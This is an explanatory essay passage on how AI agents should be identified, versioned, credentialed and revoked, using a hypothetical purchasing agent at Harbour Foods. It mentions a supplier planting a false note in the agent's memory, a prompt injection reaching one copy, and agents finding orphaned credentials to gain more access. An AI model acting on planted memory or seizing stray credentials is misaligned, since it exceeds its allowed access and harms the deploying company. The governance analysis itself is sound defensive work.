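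Of the changes to an agent, adding a tool affects its permissions most. A tool for editing the stock database enlarges the agent's action-space, and somebody should approve that access separately, even if the agent's identifier stays the same. Having placed a thousand orders correctly is no evidence that the agent can edit a database safely. If it corrupts the stock count, the company will want to know who connected the tool.

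Accumulated memory is the most awkward of the five changes because nobody decides to make it. Suppose a catalogue falsely claims that Northside gives Harbour Foods a special discount, and the agent saves this as a fact. Months later it still favours Northside. The model, settings and role are all the same, so the only identifier that would differ is the session identifier, which changes with every task anyway. Regular backups of the memory would let an investigator see what the agent had stored when it placed an order, and let the company restore a version without the false note. Harbour Foods should also test the agent with its current memory, because a test of a fresh copy would miss the problem. Northside would deserve most of the blame for planting the note, though Harbour Foods let a supplier's text into the agent's memory unchecked.

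If Harbour Foods runs a hundred parallel copies of the agent, it is responsible for all of them. With a limit of $500 per order, the copies could spend $50,000 by placing one order each, so the budget has to belong to the role, not to each instance. A fault in the model or the instructions probably affects every copy, so one copy's mistakes should count against all of them. But a prompt injection may have reached only one copy, in which case the company could stop that copy and let the other 99 continue. To tell which has happened, it needs to log an instance or session number alongside the agent's identifier.

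### A definition that leaves out the model

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, propose a definition that covers all these changes. They treat an agent as an identity record (I), a durable memory (M) and a versioned "body" (B), which includes its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness and the server are replaceable. If someone replaces only these, the following must hold:

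I₂ = I₁, B₂ = B₁, and M₂ continues M₁

Editing an agent's instructions or adding a tool creates a new version of its body, and version numbers mark the body before and after the change. The agent remains the same one if the change was properly authorised and the records link the two versions. Its memory may grow, but nobody may silently reset it. If someone copies the agent and governs the copy independently, the copy is a new agent and needs a new identity.

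This suits a company that wants continuous records and the freedom to change vendors. It is less useful for judging trustworthiness, because the purchasing agent could switch to a much weaker model and still count as the same agent. Zhao and Zhao accept that the model affects what an agent does and how well it does it. They use "identity" in a functional sense and make no claim about consciousness or personhood.

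Anyone who copies an agent's files to a second server also copies its identifier, so the identifier can't show which copy has authority to act. One proposed solution is to number each period of authority. Before moving the agent, an operator stops the old copy and raises the number, for example from 7 to 8. The new copy acts under number 8, and systems that check the number refuse late requests under number 7. Numbering doesn't stop a malicious copy that has working credentials and uses services that don't check the number. To stop it, the company running the agent would have to revoke the credentials.

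Zhao and Zhao tested the design with their own software, Enoch. An agent kept its identity record, memory, code version and past task numbers when it moved to another computer, switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and changed chat apps. In a separate supervised test, it moved from Codex to another system, Muse, and back five times without a failed attempt. These were small tests of whether records survive a move, and Zhao and Zhao point out that they do not show that an agent behaves the same way afterwards.

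There is some evidence that an agent that appears to pick up where it left off may not be the same agent. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes persistent agents that could resume a conversation in an apparently appropriate way but identify themselves as the underlying model, with answers such as "I'm Claude, an AI assistant". A user could easily have thought that the same agent was back. The study covers one model family and one deployment, although someone else independently reported the same fault three months later. Asking an agent to identify itself is therefore a poor way to establish its identity.

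Researchers have begun to measure continuity of behaviour. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes scoring agents on identifiability, continuity, consistency, persistence and recovery. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether agents keep to a written identity in ordinary use, and finds that they selectively leave parts of it out. It also raises the question of who has the authority to change that identity. This matters in practice for an agent such as Ada, described in *Measuring What Persists* (2026). Ada runs on an ordinary Claude model, and its identity comes entirely from text that its software adds to the model's input, including a list of eleven values. Anyone who can edit that text can change how Ada behaves without changing the model.

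### Should identity data be fixed or temporary?

Booth and colleagues ask whether the metadata in an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. The main argument for fixed metadata is accountability. A supplier can recognise an agent it has dealt with before, an auditor can follow a year of its orders, and the company can block it everywhere under one name. If the purchasing agent had a new identity for every order, someone would have to link hundreds of identities before noticing that it kept buying the wrong toner.

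The main argument for temporary data is security. A thief can't do much with an identity that expires when the task ends, and nobody has to remember to delete it. Temporary data is also less likely to be out of date. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends a short-lived, unique identity for each agent, bound to claims that others can verify. This is partly because agents are often short-lived, update themselves and act for many users at once. A temporary identifier also makes it harder for shops to track an agent's user.

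Much of this disagreement disappears if the identifier, the credential and the permissions can have different lifetimes. An employee can keep one staff number for twenty years, get a new door pass every year and have the key to the archive for an afternoon. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) similarly proposes a long-lived identity tied to the organisation, with permissions that last for a task or session. NIST stresses that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials and permissions, which is compatible with a permanent entry in the company's register.

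Sub-agents are a harder case. If the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent that reads one catalogue and stops after forty seconds, a permanent public identifier for the sub-agent would be of little use. A log entry linking it to the purchasing agent is enough.

### How SPIFFE identifies running software

Many companies already give their programs short-lived credentials automatically. One framework for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which calls a running program a "workload". Booth and colleagues are considering it for NIST's demonstration, along with SPIRE, software that puts it into practice. For the purchasing agent, it would work roughly as follows:

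1. An administrator registers a name, such as "harbour-foods/purchasing-agent", and lists the facts a program must match to receive it. These might include the server, the system account it runs under and the hash of its software package.
2. A helper program on the server proves to SPIRE's central service which machine it is running on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. When the agent's software starts, it asks the helper for an identity without giving a password. The helper checks with the operating system which account and package the request comes from.
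4. If the facts match, the software receives a private key and a signed identity document bearing the registered name. The document might last an hour, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires.
5. The software presents the document to other services and proves that it holds the key. Any service that trusts Harbour Foods' SPIRE installation can check the name.

This removes the need to keep a long-lived password or key in a file, where another agent might find it. It also stops a program on an unregistered machine from obtaining the agent's name. But copies that match the same facts will all receive the same name unless the administrator registers them separately.

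A SPIFFE document shows that a program matched its registration, which is better evidence of how a conventional program will behave than of how an agent will. An unchanged payroll program should calculate the same salary from the same hours. *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, from the consultancy Infosys, contrasts an ordinary service account, which connects one workload to one system under fixed assumptions, with an agent, which chooses its own actions and tools. Those choices depend on instructions and memory that may be stored outside the program, and on a model that may run on the vendor's server.

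Suppose the purchasing agent receives an identity document on Monday. On Wednesday an employee edits its instructions, and the agent saves the false note about Northside. The document it receives on Friday has the same name and is just as valid. The administrator could add a hash of the instructions to the registration, so that the agent could not renew its identity until someone approved the edit. This wouldn't work for memory, because memory changes with almost every task and a new hash wouldn't show whether a change mattered. Even if nothing about the agent changes, its model can respond badly to a catalogue it has never seen.

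1Password, which sells software for managing credentials, argues that agents need authentication and authorisation that adapt in real time as their behaviour changes. Harbour Foods would have to detect those changes through tests and monitoring, because SPIFFE doesn't check behaviour.

### From issue to revocation

An agent's identity needs an owner from the start. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* recommends naming a business owner and a technical owner when the company creates the identity, and checking periodically that both are still the right people. Entrust sells identity products, but following this advice costs almost nothing. At Harbour Foods, the head of procurement could decide whether the company still needs the agent, and an engineer would know how to stop it.

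Later changes have to reach every system that recognises the agent. Booth and colleagues are considering using SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, to send them. Companies use SCIM to create, update and remove accounts automatically. If Harbour Foods retires the agent in its central register, SCIM can pass the change to the stockroom and payment systems, but not to a supplier that isn't connected to the register.

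If a thief copies the agent's key, Harbour Foods should revoke the key and issue a new one under the same identifier, so that the agent's history stays in one place. If the agent itself is faulty, the company needs to suspend the identifier and everything issued under it, because a new key would let the agent keep operating. When the company retires an agent, it should never reuse the identifier. Otherwise an investigator could find two agents' orders under the same name and blame the wrong agent.

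Forgotten agents are hard to revoke because nobody is looking for them. Infosys cites a 2025 survey from the identity security industry in which machine identities outnumbered people by more than 80 to 1, and nearly half of those machine identities had sensitive or privileged access. Companies that sell identity security benefit from a high count, and most of these identities probably belong to ordinary programs, but AI agents will add to the total. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access, so a forgotten agent's key is dangerous even if that agent never runs again.

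Short-lived credentials solve less of this problem than they appear to, because SPIRE will renew a forgotten agent's identity document every hour for years if the agent is still running and still matches its registration. The registration also needs an end date, after which the agent stops unless one of its owners renews the registration. Harbour Foods would occasionally lose an agent it still wanted, but it would soon notice that the agent's work wasn't being done.

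A deployer can also abandon an identity deliberately. If several suppliers have blocked PA-0417-2291 for cancelling orders late, Harbour Foods could delete it and start the same software as PA-0533-1108, with "None reported" under incidents. Suppliers that keep records only by agent identifier would have nothing recorded against the new agent. Keeping records by company as well would let them connect the two agents, unless Harbour Foods also set up a new company. Suppliers can make replacing an agent less worthwhile by giving every unfamiliar agent a low limit at first, but the limit would also restrict honest newcomers.

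The opposite trick is to keep an agent's good name but replace its model and instructions. A deployer could build up two years of good orders with a careful agent, then make it much more aggressive. A permanent identifier helps with this deception because suppliers continue to trust the name. They would need to see when the configuration changed and how the agent has performed since.

A company may give an agent a new identity for reasons other than escaping its record. Harbour Foods may have rebuilt the agent properly after its mistakes, in which case it would be unfair to hold every old incident against the new version. A link from the new entry to the old one would let a supplier read both and decide how much the old incidents matter. The company has little reason to volunteer the link, so it would probably appear only if a registry required it, and the registry could check it only by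 comparing the two agents.

### Person, software or both?

One view is that an agent's identity should be tied mainly to the person or organisation responsible for it. Companies usually outlast the agents they run, and they can pay compensation, which software can't. But if Harbour Foods runs forty agents, the company's name alone isn't enough to identify which one to switch off.

Attaching identity to the software answers that question and helps a vendor warn everyone who uses a faulty version. But a supplier that knows only the exact program and model doesn't know whom to bill. Two companies could also run identical software, with one supervising it carefully and the other ignoring it.

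Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal. "Thick" identity separates agents from one another as lasting units with stable, coherent goals. They think thick identity will become necessary as people supervise agents less closely, because punishing a person cannot prevent harm that the person had no way to foresee or stop. The law would then have to give the agents themselves a reason to behave, which it can't do if the penalty falls on the wrong agent.

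Their solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity owned by people and run by AI agents. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate traceable to its human owners, which would provide thin identity. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could pass limited permissions to other agents. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it would share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of resources.

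This avoids deciding which model or copy is the "real" agent. An A-corp could replace every model it used and remain the same legal entity, as a company does when its staff change. The argument for thick identity is much more speculative than the argument for thin identity, because it assumes that agents have goals steady enough for a fine to influence. The purchasing agent that trusts a false note about Northside isn't weighing penalties, so the threat of a fine wouldn't make it choose better. Arbel and colleagues say their argument does not depend on AI being conscious, but it does depend on agents planning ahead and responding to incentives. For an agent that buys toner, thin identity and a switch that someone can find seem to be enough.

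SpruceID and NIST both favour giving an agent its own identity and linking that identity to the agent's owner or operator. This requires more upkeep than identifying either one alone, but it works better when only one of them changes.

Suppose Harbour Foods sells its warehouses to Dockside Foods, and the purchasing agent goes with them. The model, instructions, tools and memory stay the same, so an identity attached only to the software would not change, even though the suppliers had agreed to give credit to Harbour Foods, not to Dockside. If identity were attached only to the company, Dockside's agent would have no history. If it were attached to both, Dockside would register the agent under a new identifier, with PA-0417-2291 recorded as its predecessor. Suppliers could look at the agent's past orders but would decide afresh whether to give Dockside credit, and Harbour Foods would still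 be responsible for anything the agent bought before the sale.
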